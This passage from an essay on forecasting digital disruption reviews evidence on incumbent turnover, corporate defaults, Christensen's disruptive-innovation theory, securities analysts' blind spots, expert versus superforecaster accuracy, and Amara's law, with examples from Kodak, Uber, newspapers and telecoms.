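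The decline began around 2000. Michel, summarizing the underlying research, writes that turnover had been rising until then, and that it later fell among the 100 largest firms to levels last seen in the 1970s. Bennett found a similar turning point in a measure of how long firms' performance lasts, which declined from the mid-1980s until about 2000 and then rebounded. *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000* (Bessen, 2022) describes the timing as ironic, because businesspeople came to believe that disruption was speeding up just as it began to slow. Christensen had published *The Innovator's Dilemma*, the book that did most to spread the idea, in 1997.

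If the rate is constant, a 10 percent chance of dropping out of the top four over four years becomes about 23 percent over ten, and a 20 percent chance becomes about 43 percent. A forecaster in 2005 who used the late-1990s rate would therefore have expected nearly twice as much turnover as the later rate implies. Both ten-year figures are probably somewhat high, because firms that only just make the top four drop out more easily than the rest.

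Turnover is also a loose measure of disruption. A firm that slips from fourth place to fifth counts as displaced, even if its sales grew and its rival overtook it just by making better tires. Conversely, the four largest newspaper companies could all have kept their ranks while losing most of their advertising. Bessen, Denk and colleagues acknowledge this in *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2021), writing that new technology is still disrupting the whole newspaper industry even though leading firms lose their places less often.

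They think the decline happened because big firms now spend heavily on software for their own use, which smaller rivals can't easily copy. Walmart's systems manage more than 100,000 items per store, and large banks use their customers' transaction data to tailor credit offers. Bessen also thinks banks have held off financial technology companies partly by making it hard for customers to transfer their data. Acquisitions don't seem to explain the decline, because the top four firms haven't been buying more companies than before. If the software explanation is right, digital technology has protected many of the incumbents that forecasters expected it to ruin.

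### New companies in the Fortune 500

In about 2019, strategy professor Julian Birkinshaw found that 63 of the 500 American companies with the highest revenue had been formed in or after 1994, the year of the first online sales (London Business School, *The truth about disruption for big business*). Most of the 63 were spinoffs or restructurings of older businesses. Only 14, or fewer than 3 percent of the 500, had started without older assets, among them Amazon, Alphabet, Facebook, Netflix and Tesla.

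Birkinshaw showed the analysis to colleagues and classes of executives, and reports that most of them "hate it". Some of their objections are good. The list leaves out private companies and does not identify incumbents that survive with lower profits, such as hotel chains that now pay commissions to booking sites. It also counts how many newcomers became large, whereas a forecaster wants to know how many incumbents shrank. Just two newcomers, Google and Facebook, took advertising from thousands of newspapers. The list also misses disruption by older companies. Apple counts as a survivor because it dates from 1976, although its iPhone helped to ruin Nokia's phone business and Kodak's plans for printing.

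The pattern across industries is more useful than the total. Birkinshaw found that new firms had driven out old ones mainly in technology, retail and media. Fortune sorts the 500 companies into 21 sectors, so this happened in 3 of 21 sectors over 25 years, or about 6 percent of sectors a decade. At that base rate, only a fifth of the invented analyst's alarms would be right. This estimate is very rough, and the rate would probably be higher for narrower industries, since newspapers are only one part of media and taxis aren't on the list.

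### What happens to companies in disrupted industries

Consultants often quote a much worse number. BCG's *Creating Value from Disruption (While Others Disappear)* (2017) reports that only 33 percent of companies came through a disruption of their industry successfully. It counts the other 67 percent as failures because they closed, were sold to another company, or went years without gaining value. BCG, which sells advice on such transformations, doesn't give the number of companies or the period it studied. The disruptions it counts include airline deregulation and a jump in oil prices as well as new technology.

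The figure also applies only to industries already hit by a disruption. If that happens to 10 percent of industries in a decade, and two thirds of the companies in them fail in BCG's sense, fewer than 7 percent of all companies fail this way. An executive who hears that "two thirds of companies fail to survive disruption" could easily overestimate the risk tenfold.

Counting every acquired company as a failure is a mistake, as BCG's own success stories show. One was Monsanto, which moved from chemicals to genetically modified seeds and which Bayer bought in 2018 for about $63 billion. Another was the newspaper publisher Gannett, which split in two in 2015. A rival chain bought its newspaper business in 2019. BCG's rule would now count both as failures, although Monsanto's shareholders did very well. Reeves and Whitaker's *Disruption, Delusions, and Defenses in Digital Transformation* cited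 the original article two years after it appeared, in support of something that "we know", again without a sample.

### Disruption and corporate defaults

The best evidence on how much disruption hurts incumbents comes from the bond market, where failure has a clear definition and a date. The economists Becker and Ivashina (2022), in *Disruption and Credit Markets*, studied American companies with bonds outstanding between 1970 and 2019. By disruption they mean that less established firms take significant market share from incumbents. They couldn't observe this directly in every industry, so they used signs that newcomers were doing well over the previous five years:

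- how much money venture capital funds invested in the industry
- how well those investments paid off
- what share of the industry's listed companies had recently gone public

They then checked whether incumbents defaulted in the following year, leaving out companies that had gone public in the past five years. They also controlled for the state of the economy each year and for permanent differences between industries.

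Venture investment, new listings and venture returns each predicted more defaults. In the paper's preferred model, the average yearly risk of default is 0.7 percent. A rise of one standard deviation, a fairly typical amount of variation, increases that risk to 1.2 percent for venture investment, 1.7 percent for new listings and 4.3 percent for venture returns. Over five years, those rates compound to about 6, 8 and 20 percent, compared with 3.5 percent at the average rate, so most incumbents avoid default even in the highest case. The figure for venture returns depends heavily on the model. In a simpler model, which fits rare events less well, the same rise increases the five-year risk only from an average of 4.9 percent to 7.1 percent.

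Becker and Ivashina found that past defaults don't predict venture investment or new listings, which makes it less likely that investors were simply funding newcomers in industries that were already weak. They still warn against reading their results as the effect of venture capital on defaults, because they think one underlying change helps new firms and hurts old ones. Their patent data fit this explanation, since defaults rise after inventors file many patents in an industry, especially when the inventors are individuals instead of companies. In *Measuring Creative Destruction*, Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026) measure a firm's exposure to other firms' patents by comparing those patents with the firm's description of its technology. They likewise find that more exposed firms later lose profits, revenue and jobs.

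Established firms that default have usually lost market share first. United, Delta, American and several other U.S. airlines lost share to Southwest and JetBlue for years before they defaulted. A forecaster could have used that loss as an early warning. Bond buyers seem to use such warnings, since they demand higher yields from companies in industries where newcomers are thriving.

The method misses disruption that comes from another industry. Becker and Ivashina cite Google, which took newspapers' advertising but was never classified as a newspaper. A company can also be disrupted without defaulting, because one with little debt can lose half its revenue and still pay its creditors. Becker and Ivashina found no clear increase in defaults among companies with very little debt, or among those worth more than $10 billion.

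That exception may help to settle a disagreement between Bessen, who finds that turnover among market leaders has fallen, and Becker and Ivashina (2019), who wrote in an earlier article with the same title that it had increased. They also wrote that the default rate on American corporate bonds rose from 0.12 percent in the first half of the period from 1970 to 2016 to 0.46 percent in the second. The two studies cover different periods, and turnover was rising for part of Becker and Ivashina's second half. The very largest firms may well have become safer, too, while mid-sized ones became more exposed. Some of the rise in defaults probably has nothing to do with disruption, because risky companies could rarely sell bonds before the late 1970s.

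### The Cisco and IMD forecast

In June 2015 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, and IMD, a Swiss business school, forecast that digital disruption "will displace approximately 40 percent of incumbent companies" in each of 12 industries within five years (Cisco, *Executives Expect Digital Disruption to Displace 4 in 10 Incumbents by Industry*, 2015).

The 2015 forecast came from a survey of 941 business leaders in 13 countries. *Digital Vortex 2019* (Yokoi, Shan and colleagues, 2019), a later report in the same series, prints the survey question: how many companies will lose their place in their industry's top ten because of digital disruption over the next five years? The forecast was therefore an average of executives' guesses about the top ten. In its press release, Cisco presented it as a statement about incumbents in general, and wrote "executives expect" in the headline but "will"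 in the text. Cisco had an interest in the result because it sold equipment and consulting to companies worried about digital disruption.

The executives' other answers don't fit well with such a high number. In the same survey, 45 percent of companies didn't think digital disruption deserved their board's attention. Yokoi and colleagues report that only 27 percent of executives in 2015 expected it to have a major or transformative impact. Perhaps many of them thought it would affect other companies and not their own.

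Nobody can score the forecast exactly. That would take a list of the top ten companies in each industry in 2015 and 2020, but it is unclear from the question whether to rank them by sales or market value, or whether to count one country or the whole world. Someone would also have to decide which of the displaced companies lost their places because of digital disruption rather than the pandemic, which upset nearly every industry in 2020.

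As a rough check, Bessen's 10 percent chance of leaving the top four within four years is equivalent to about 12 percent over five. The forecast was more than 3 times that rate, and 1.6 times the higher rate of the late 1990s. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the executives because companies ranked ninth or tenth lose their places more easily than those at the top, but it also favors them because Bessen counts turnover from every cause, not just digital disruption. Cisco had listed financial services among the industries with the most potential for disruption, yet JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citigroup were the four largest American banks in both 2015 and 2020. The forecast was probably too high by a factor of at least two.

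In 2019 the executives expected, on average, that 3.5 of the top ten companies in their industry would be displaced by a new deadline of 2024. Yokoi and colleagues cited the recent departures of Dell, Safeway and DuPont from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as evidence that displacement was under way, though they noted that companies leave the index for many reasons, including mergers. Dell's founder had taken it private, another supermarket chain had bought Safeway, and DuPont had merged with Dow Chemical. Dell returned to the index in 2024. IMD reported in *The digital vortex is accelerating, but companies don’t have a clear plan* (2021) that major or transformative disruption was affecting every sector. The executives may well have felt that it was, but how much disruption managers feel is a poor guide to how many of their companies lose their positions.

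### Christensen's theory as a forecasting tool

A forecaster can do better than the base rate by finding a trait that distinguishes the industries most at risk. Christensen's theory is the most famous attempt. In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), he and Michael Raynor described a sequence that the management scholars Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh later divided into four elements. In this sequence, incumbents steadily improve their products for their best customers. The products become better than many customers need, which leaves room for something cheaper and simpler. The incumbents could respond to a newcomer that offers it, but they don't, because its customers look unprofitable. The newcomer then improves until the incumbents flounder.

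Statistical studies had given Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation little support. He blamed their crude measures and argued that careful study of individual cases would show that the theory worked. King and Baatartogtokh followed this suggestion in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They collected 77 examples of disruption from Christensen's books and questioned at least one expert on each, without mentioning the theory until the end. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favored Christensen.

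| Element | Cases that fit | Share of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The products went beyond what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

King and Baatartogtokh found seven cases with all four elements, including Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks. If the elements were unrelated, chance would produce four or five such cases. The elements therefore seem only weakly related, although the theory holds that each leads to the next.

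The second element did worst. When asked whether surgery had become better than patients needed before less invasive methods arrived, one doctor replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" A defender of the theory could reasonably object to the question because it asked whether products had improved faster than *most* customers could absorb, while a newcomer needs only some customers who would happily accept less.

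Many incumbents also had no good way to respond. Christensen and Raynor thought that post offices should have offered e-mail, but their managers had little control over prices or labor and no experience with software. In at least 40 percent of the cases, changing conditions had made large scale more valuable, as when railroads let a few big meatpackers undersell local butchers. In at least 30 percent, newcomers won partly because there were so many of them. When thousands of newcomers and a few incumbents try different ideas, one of the newcomers will probably find the best one, but a forecaster can't predict which one on that basis.

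Christensen had already picked all 77 cases as disruptions, so a 62 percent rate of floundering is surprisingly low. This selection also means that the study can't show how often the same elements appear in industries where no disruption follows (*f* in the formula for false alarms).

Jill Lepore, a Harvard historian, attacked Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation in the New Yorker in June 2014. She argued that he had chosen his cases to fit the theory and stopped following them too soon. His main example was the disk drive industry, where he said the makers of each new, smaller drive had beaten the leaders. Lepore pointed out that Seagate, one of the supposed victims, was the world's largest disk drive company by 1997. She also described the Disruptive Growth Fund, which opened in March 2000 to invest according to Christensen's ideas and lost 64 percent in less than a year,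 while the Nasdaq lost 50 percent. The fund's losses are weak evidence about the theory, because it was a single fund and it opened at the peak of a bubble.

Christensen told Bloomberg Businessweek that the article was "a criminal act of dishonesty", and complained that Lepore had ignored his later books, which addressed many of the problems. They disagreed about Seagate partly because they looked at different periods. As Christensen wrote, Seagate was slow to sell 3.5-inch drives and temporarily lost its lead. It then recovered, and in 1996 it bought Conner Peripherals, the newcomer that had beaten it. Christensen's account would have been more useful to an investor with a two-year horizon, and Lepore's to one with a ten-year horizon.

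Raynor tested disruption theory in experiments described in *The Innovator's Manifesto* (2011). He gave business students real plans for new ventures that Intel had funded, without telling them the results, and asked which had survived. Learning the theory made students up to 50 percent more accurate at picking survivors. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the students couldn't adjust their answers to fit the outcome. But if only a tenth of such ventures survive, a 50 percent improvement means 15 correct picks in 100 instead of 10. The ventures also all came from one company, Raynor had helped develop the theory he was testing, and a venture can survive for years without disrupting an established firm.

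Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, two marketing professors, tested the theory on technologies instead of ventures. In *Demystifying Disruption* (2011) they followed 36 technologies in seven markets and focused on those that started out worse than the existing technology on the quality customers cared about most, which Christensen considers the dangerous ones. They found that incumbents introduced these technologies as often as newcomers did, that they weren't cheaper than the older technologies, and that they rarely disrupted firms. Starting out worse was associated with a lower risk of disruption. Rival technologies also overtook each other repeatedly, so a forecaster who saw a new technology pull ahead couldn't assume it would stay ahead. Seven markets is a small number, but this study is more useful to a forecaster than the 77 cases because it includes technologies that disrupted nobody.

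### Christensen's own forecasts

Several of Christensen's forecasts clearly failed besides his prediction about universities. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower warned that disk drive companies were ignoring 1.8-inch drives in a way that was "eerily familiar" from earlier sizes, and that those that stuck with 2.5-inch drives would lose out to newcomers. When Gary Marks, an executive at Conner Peripherals, disagreed in a letter to the editor, they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against." The 1.8-inch drives found a large new market in Apple's iPod but never displaced 2.5-inch drives, and by 2015 nobody made the smaller size. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-rays and other radiation imaging. Instead, radiation imaging improved so quickly that ultrasound remained mainly in specialized uses such as prenatal care. King and Baatartogtokh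 collected both examples to criticize his theory, so we can't use them to estimate how often his forecasts failed.

In a 2007 interview with BusinessWeek, Christensen said his theory of disruptive innovation predicted that Apple "won't succeed with the iPhone." He reasoned that it was a better phone for people who already bought good phones, so Nokia and the other incumbents would fight hard to beat it. Nokia's handset business collapsed within about four years, which London Business School considers unusually fast.

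In a 2015 article in Harvard Business Review, Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald explained the iPhone's success by saying it had disrupted the laptop as people's main way of getting online. They also wrote that Uber wasn't a disruptive innovation in Christensen's sense, because it had started with people who already used taxis and offered them a better service. That is consistent with the theory, but it means the theory would have given taxi companies no warning about Uber. The laptop explanation may be right, but to use it, a forecaster in 2007 would have had to compare the iPhone with laptops instead of phones, which Christensen himself didn't do.

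## Who forecast well, and why errors run both ways

Mary Benner, a management scholar, read thousands of pages of securities analysts' reports on incumbents in two industries that faced a new technology. She found that for years the analysts hardly mentioned it. They ought to have a good view of an approaching disruption, because they follow a handful of companies closely and question the managers every quarter.

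### What analysts wrote about

In *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities* (2008), Benner studied digital photography and voice over internet protocol (VoIP), which carries phone calls over the internet. She concluded that analysts largely left both technologies out of their reports, and that the technologies seemed to have little influence on recommendations or share prices for several years.

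Her next study, *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* (Benner, 2010), found that analysts paid more attention to incumbents' strategies when they extended the old technology than when they adopted the new one, and viewed them more favorably. For photography, she coded 814 reports on Kodak and Polaroid from 1990 to 2001, written by analysts at five banks and brokers, according to *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Between 1990 and 1996 the analysts mentioned APS, a new film format, 144 times, and Photo CD, Kodak's disc for storing film pictures, 38 times. They never mentioned the DCS 100, Kodak's first professional digital camera, although the press ran 493 articles about the company's new digital products in those years. When analysts upgraded Kodak's shares to "buy",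 they cited film. They began to acknowledge the importance of digital photography only in 2001.

The analysts had some reason not to mention the camera. Kodak sold so few professional digital cameras in those years that they brought in well under a thousandth of its revenue, so leaving them out didn't make a forecast of next year's profit less accurate. But low sales don't fully explain the silence, because the analysts were enthusiastic about film-based products that were also unproven. Benner found that those products generally didn't succeed.

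The lack of reaction in share prices is harder to excuse, because a share price is supposed to reflect profits far into the future. If a company would otherwise earn the same profit forever, and investors require a yearly return *r*, the part of its value that comes from profits after year *n* is:

share of value = 1 / (1 + *r*)ⁿ

Investors who require a 10 percent return should value a company's shares 15 percent lower if they know its profits will vanish in twenty years, 39 percent lower if in ten years, and 62 percent lower if in five. For a shareholder, ignoring digital cameras was therefore a small mistake in 1981 but a large one in 1996, five years before film sales began to fall.

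For telephones, Benner coded 420 reports by analysts at two banks on Verizon, Qwest, SBC and BellSouth, the regional companies left by the breakup of AT&T's old monopoly. The reports date from 2002, when the VoIP company Vonage started, to 2005. Analysts ignored the incumbents' own VoIP products but mentioned the companies' applications to sell long-distance service nearly 800 times. Mentions measure attention, not accuracy, so the study can't give a ratio error. It does show that analysts focused heavily on long-distance revenue, which internet and mobile calls would soon make much less valuable.

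### Why analysts preferred the old business

In the 2000s, VoIP let cable and telephone companies sell the same bundle of phone, internet and television service. Benner and Ranganathan (2013), in *Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies*, followed nine of these companies from 2001 to 2008. Analysts were consistently more positive about the cable companies, even after the study controlled for differences in financial performance and capabilities.

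The difference in recommendations depended on who owned the shares. Cable companies' shareholders mostly wanted growth, while telephone companies' shareholders wanted steady profits, and analysts' recommendations followed those preferences. As some growth investors moved from cable into telephone shares, the gap in recommendations shrank. Analysts have good reasons to care what investors want, because the brokers that employ them earn trading commissions from large funds, and fund managers vote in the rankings that affect analysts' pay. Still, cable companies later made a lot of money from broadband, so some of the analysts' preference for cable may have been good judgment that the study's controls missed.

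Analysts' opinions also seem to affect what incumbents do. Benner and Ranganathan (2012), in *Offsetting Illegitimacy*, studied photography, telephone and newspaper companies. An earlier conference version describes how they compared each company with itself from year to year and used food companies as a control group. When analysts' average recommendation got worse, companies facing a new technology cut their capital spending the next year by more than other companies did. In 2004 Verizon's chief executive, Ivan Seidenberg, told a meeting of analysts that "our Company cannot be afraid of you". Companies in the study that kept investing despite worse ratings were more likely to announce share buybacks, which usually raise the share price.

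This is suggestive, but bad news about a company could cause both a downgrade and a spending cut. Capital spending is also a crude measure of investment in new technology, since it includes spending on older technology, such as a newspaper's purchase of a printing press.

In *The Influence of Analysts on Innovation*, Benner and Beunza (2023) later proposed an explanation of how analysts become attached to old categories and measures. An analyst needs a category for a company, a story about how it makes money, and a set of numbers that connect the story to the share price. A newcomer with a high share price and no profit fits no existing category, so analysts experiment. When Amazon's shares reached $400, some compared it with the bookseller Barnes & Noble and others with the computer maker Dell, and they eventually created an "Internet and New Media" category. Once a company earns steady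 profits, analysts settle on the measures that best predict its share price and are reluctant to give them up. For example, they still treated PepsiCo as a drinks company when it owned Taco Bell, Pizza Hut and KFC. They also kept counting Verizon's traditional phone lines after it had begun replacing copper wires with fiber, and became more willing to use new measures only when the fiber brought in revenue that the old ones couldn't explain.

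Benner and Beunza built this theory from earlier studies and didn't test it on new data, but it helps explain why analysts could be too pessimistic about Kodak's digital cameras and too optimistic about start-ups. In 2019, for example, one team of analysts asked whether Uber would become the next Amazon and set a $65 target for its shares. A year later, with the pandemic keeping riders at home, the shares traded at about half that.

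### Specialists and trained generalists

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done the best-known work on who forecasts well. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected probabilities from 284 political and economic experts and scored them once the outcomes were known. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big idea. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) recall in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* that experts struggled to beat both people from other fields and forecasts based only on past rates of change. They also complain that people exaggerate the result by claiming the book showed experts were no better than chimps throwing darts.

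Tetlock's next project found that some amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, were much better than others at forecasting world events. This is weak evidence about forecasts of industries ten years ahead, because most of the questions had horizons of one to six months, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out. At about a year, ordinary participants did about as well as chance at picking the more likely outcome, though superforecasters still did substantially better.

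The 2024 article has more relevant evidence. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chances that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast border changes. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) over all three horizons.

| | Specialists | Others | Giving every case the average rate |
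|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Specialists did clearly better than the others on nuclear weapons, but no better on borders. Given one country that went nuclear within 25 years and one that didn't, specialists had assigned the first a higher probability 97 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the others, according to figures in a follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. But there were only 15 nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Tetlock and colleagues chose to study things that change slowly, and they admit the study has many shortcomings.

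Their results may carry over to identifying which industries are at risk. A nuclear weapons program takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognize. Similarly, anyone who knew both computers and newspapers could see that a database would handle classified ads better, and several insiders did, including Robert Kaiser in his 1992 memo. The results probably don't carry over to predicting the size and date of the loss, which nobody in these studies had to forecast. Disruption forecasters also get less practice, perhaps three or four chances in a career if each answer takes ten years, while a superforecaster can learn from hundreds of questions that close within months.

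### The same people wrong in both directions

A 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results for the first 38 questions with known answers.

| | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of green hydrogen in 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
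| Tons of carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |
| Average probability given to the progress AI made on four tests | 9.7% | 24.6% | It happened |

One of the four tests was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance and AI experts 8.6 percent.

The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, and overall the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts seem to be optimistic about their own technology, which helps their accuracy when the technology does well, but the sample is too small to be sure. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two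 groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither changed the other's mind much.

Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend formula.

AI systems may soon be a cheaper source of forecasts about digital disruption. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best of them would match the best human forecasters within about six months. But AI systems can't overcome the shortage of ten-year questions with known answers.

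### Insiders, analysts, investors and technologists

No comparable tournament exists for forecasts about industries. The cases from photography to banking suggest that accuracy varies at least as much within each kind of forecaster as between kinds.

| | A good forecast | A bad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents' managers | GTE on mobile subscribers in 1992 (ratio error 0.91) | Blockbuster's chief executive on Netflix, 21 months before bankruptcy |
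| Outside analysts | Forrester on online advertising in 2010 (1.0) | Andersen Consulting on online groceries in 2007 (about 17) |
| Investors with a stake | Bill Gurley on the growth of ride-hailing | Webvan's backers on orders at its first warehouse (3.3) |
| Technologists | Nathan Myhrvold on newspapers' classified ads | Nicholas Negroponte on the end of printed books |

These are extreme cases, so they aren't a basis for ranking the groups, but they fit what each group knows. Managers have sales figures that nobody else sees, and they forecast their own market quite well a year or two ahead. They do worse when the threat comes from a company with completely different costs. Technologists are good at predicting what will become possible, but vague or wrong about who will pay for it.

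Investors are the hardest to judge by their public statements. Gurley's venture capital firm, Benchmark, backed Webvan as well as Uber. A venture investor can lose only the money invested but can gain many times that amount, so a bet with a 10 percent chance of success can be a good one. Someone who makes ten such bets and argues confidently for each will, on average, be wrong about nine and may still make a large profit.

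### Why forecasts come out too low

Forecasters often measure a new product by the market for the old one. Their forecasts are too low when the new product gets people to buy more. Damodaran valued Uber by what people already spent on taxis, and his estimate of spending on rides was about a fifth of the actual figure. Benner and Beunza's examples suggest that analysts habitually rely on the old market. A telephone company that replaced a copper line with a more valuable fiber connection could appear to be shrinking if analysts counted only its phone lines. The same method produces forecasts that are too high when most customers have no reason to switch. Goldman Sachs's analysts started from everything that traditional financial companies earned, and they greatly overestimated the newcomers' prospects.

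Extending a recent trend is a different sort of mistake, because it's usually the right thing to do. Trend forecasts beat individual experts in the 2022 tournament, and they did best in the studies of old technology forecasts by Fye and Mullins. But they fail at turning points. Suppose an industry grows for nineteen years and collapses in the twentieth. Someone who always predicts another year of growth will be right nineteen times but will miss the collapse, the year that matters most to the industry's owners. PwC's 2005 newspaper forecast failed in this way, as did Craig Moffett's forecast of a "trickle" of cord-cutters.

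Accuracy also depends on what the forecaster holds constant. In 2015 eMarketer expected pay TV to lose a fixed number of households a year, and its forecast of losses was far too low. In 2019 John Hodulik of UBS expected it to lose a fixed percentage and was almost exactly right. Both extended a trend, but Hodulik made his forecast when the decline was already well under way.

Small risks add up faster than people expect. If an industry has a 3 percent chance of disruption each year, its chance over a longer period is:

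chance over *T* years = 1 − (1 − 0.03)ᵀ

That comes to 26 percent over ten years and 53 percent over 25. Tetlock and colleagues cite a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how much the probability grows over time. Their own forecasters only partly showed this tendency. On average, they underestimated the probability of border changes but overestimated the probability that nuclear weapons would spread.

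Managers and analysts may also play down a threat because the existing business pays them. The cable and telephone study is the best evidence for this because it compared analysts' reactions to the same strategy at companies with different shareholders. The evidence about managers is mostly anecdotal. For example, Knight Ridder's publishers resisted pooling their websites, and a former engineer remembers Kodak protecting its film business. Neither example shows whether pay changed what people believed or only what they were willing to say and do.

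### Why forecasts come out too high

Forecasters who overestimate a new technology often start from what it can do. An e-book can reach a village without a bookshop, and a robotaxi has no driver to pay, but most buyers already had bookshops or cars that suited them. Schnaars and Berenson reviewed forecasts of fast-growing markets and blamed this fascination with technology for many of the failures. The carbon capture forecasts in the 2022 tournament were 32 and 60 times too high, even though they looked only two years ahead. The superforecasters had no technology to promote, so salesmanship can't explain all of this optimism.

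Salesmanship does explain some of it, including Webvan's promises of rapid growth and probably Cisco's forecast about displaced incumbents. Analysts have a related incentive. Benner and Ranganathan cite research showing that analysts favor growth stocks, which generate more trading for brokers and make better investment banking clients. Other researchers found that analysts are more likely to leave expenses out of their earnings forecasts for growth companies, and that the omitted items helped to predict later earnings.

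Forecasters with a stake in the outcome can still be more accurate than those without one. Gurley had money in Uber, and his forecast was much closer than that of Damodaran, who had none. Tetlock and colleagues expected nuclear specialists to exaggerate the danger because a greater danger would make their work seem more important. The specialists did overestimate it, but by less than everyone else.

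Forecasters also tend to ignore rules and habits, perhaps because these are dull and take specialized knowledge to understand. For example, Sebastian Thrun's online courses lacked accreditation, and the new lending sites lacked insured deposits. Forecasters can also overestimate how much a rule protects an industry, as New York's medallion lenders did when they trusted a legal monopoly that covered only street hails. They need to read the rule closely enough to know exactly what it protects.

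### Testing Amara's law

Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, is known for saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, writes that nobody is sure when Amara first said it. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider quoted a similar maxim in 1965, with one year as the short run and five or ten years as the long run. Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* (2026) suggests that Amara's saying might be true because excited people forget the mundane obstacles that slow a technology and overlook how its consequences compound.

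A single mistake about the shape of the curve can produce both errors. Suppose a new product follows the substitution curve with *b* at 0.5 and reaches half the market in year 10. A forecaster gets the halfway date right but draws a straight line to it.

| Year | Straight-line forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 25% | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 75% | 92% |

This forecaster fits Amara's law perfectly, but only because they got the halfway date right, which is usually the hardest thing to forecast. Someone who expected the product to have half the market by year 5 and all of it by year 10 would overestimate its share until it had almost all of the market.

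The historical cases give the law mixed support. Digital cameras fit it well, because people predicted the switch too early for about twenty years, then doubted it just as film began to collapse. Online shopping fits Amara's version but not Licklider's, because nearly all the forecasts from around 2000 were still far too high after four to six years. Mobile phones contradict the first half of the law, since the early forecasts were too low for both 1990 and 2000. Andersen Consulting's forecast for online groceries, made nearly ten years ahead, was still far too high, which contradicts the second half.

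Recent forecasts about AI don't fit the first half either. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI experts estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts six milestones that they predicted too early and six too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasts for the end of 2025 were close to the results on several tests, and that the one clear miss, on a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low.

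Collections of old forecasts don't support the second half of Amara's law, that people underestimate a technology's effect in the long run. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead, and more than half of the innovations they listed had not arrived by the deadline. These lists are an imperfect test, because they leave out effects that nobody thought to predict. Most of them also record only whether a technology arrived, while Amara's claim was about how much it would matter.

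People usually quote Amara's law about technologies that eventually succeeded, so the examples are biased in its favor. Videotex, which Knight Ridder tried in the 1980s, failed, and nobody had underestimated its long-run effect. If The Economist is right that most technologies never recover from Gartner's "trough of disillusionment", an investor who relied on Amara's law to back every disappointing technology would lose most of those bets.

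### Failing to foresee and failing to act

A company can forecast a disruption correctly and still be ruined by it. To tell whether a company failed to forecast or failed to respond, you need a dated forecast from inside the company and a record of what it then spent. On that evidence, Kodak and Knight Ridder foresaw much of what was coming and spent money on it, but they failed at the harder job of finding a business as profitable as the old one. The lenders who financed million-dollar taxi medallions didn't foresee the threat.

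Outside pressure can stop a company that has already started to respond. Qwest and Verizon both began investing in new networks. In 2007 Qwest's chief executive said that it would not need to build a video network like Verizon's, and two years later its managers told analysts that lower capital spending had raised its cash flow. Verizon kept laying fiber to people's homes, although Morgan Stanley's analysts had written that a pullback could make them more positive about the shares. CenturyLink bought Qwest in 2011. The two companies aren't fully comparable, because Qwest had heavy debts and a thinly populated territory where fiber would have cost more per home. Verizon also changed course, selling its fiber networks in three states to Frontier in 2016 and then agreeing in 2024 to buy all of Frontier.

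Amazon had more freedom to try something new. When it began renting out computing power in 2006, many analysts recommended selling the shares, and the price fell 20 percent. Jeff Bezos kept going, and by 2022 the business had revenue of $62 billion. Benner told the Star Tribune that investors accept such moves from private companies and growth stocks, but that a company with a record of predictable earnings finds it very hard to do something entirely new.

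Doing nothing can also be the right response to a correct forecast. Suppose managers know that a business earning $100 million a year will be gone in ten years. They could spend $300 million on the technology that will replace it, with a 30 percent chance of creating something worth $800 million. The expected value is $240 million, so they would lose $60 million on average. They would do better to pay the $100 million a year to shareholders, though anyone looking back would probably accuse them of failing to foresee the decline.

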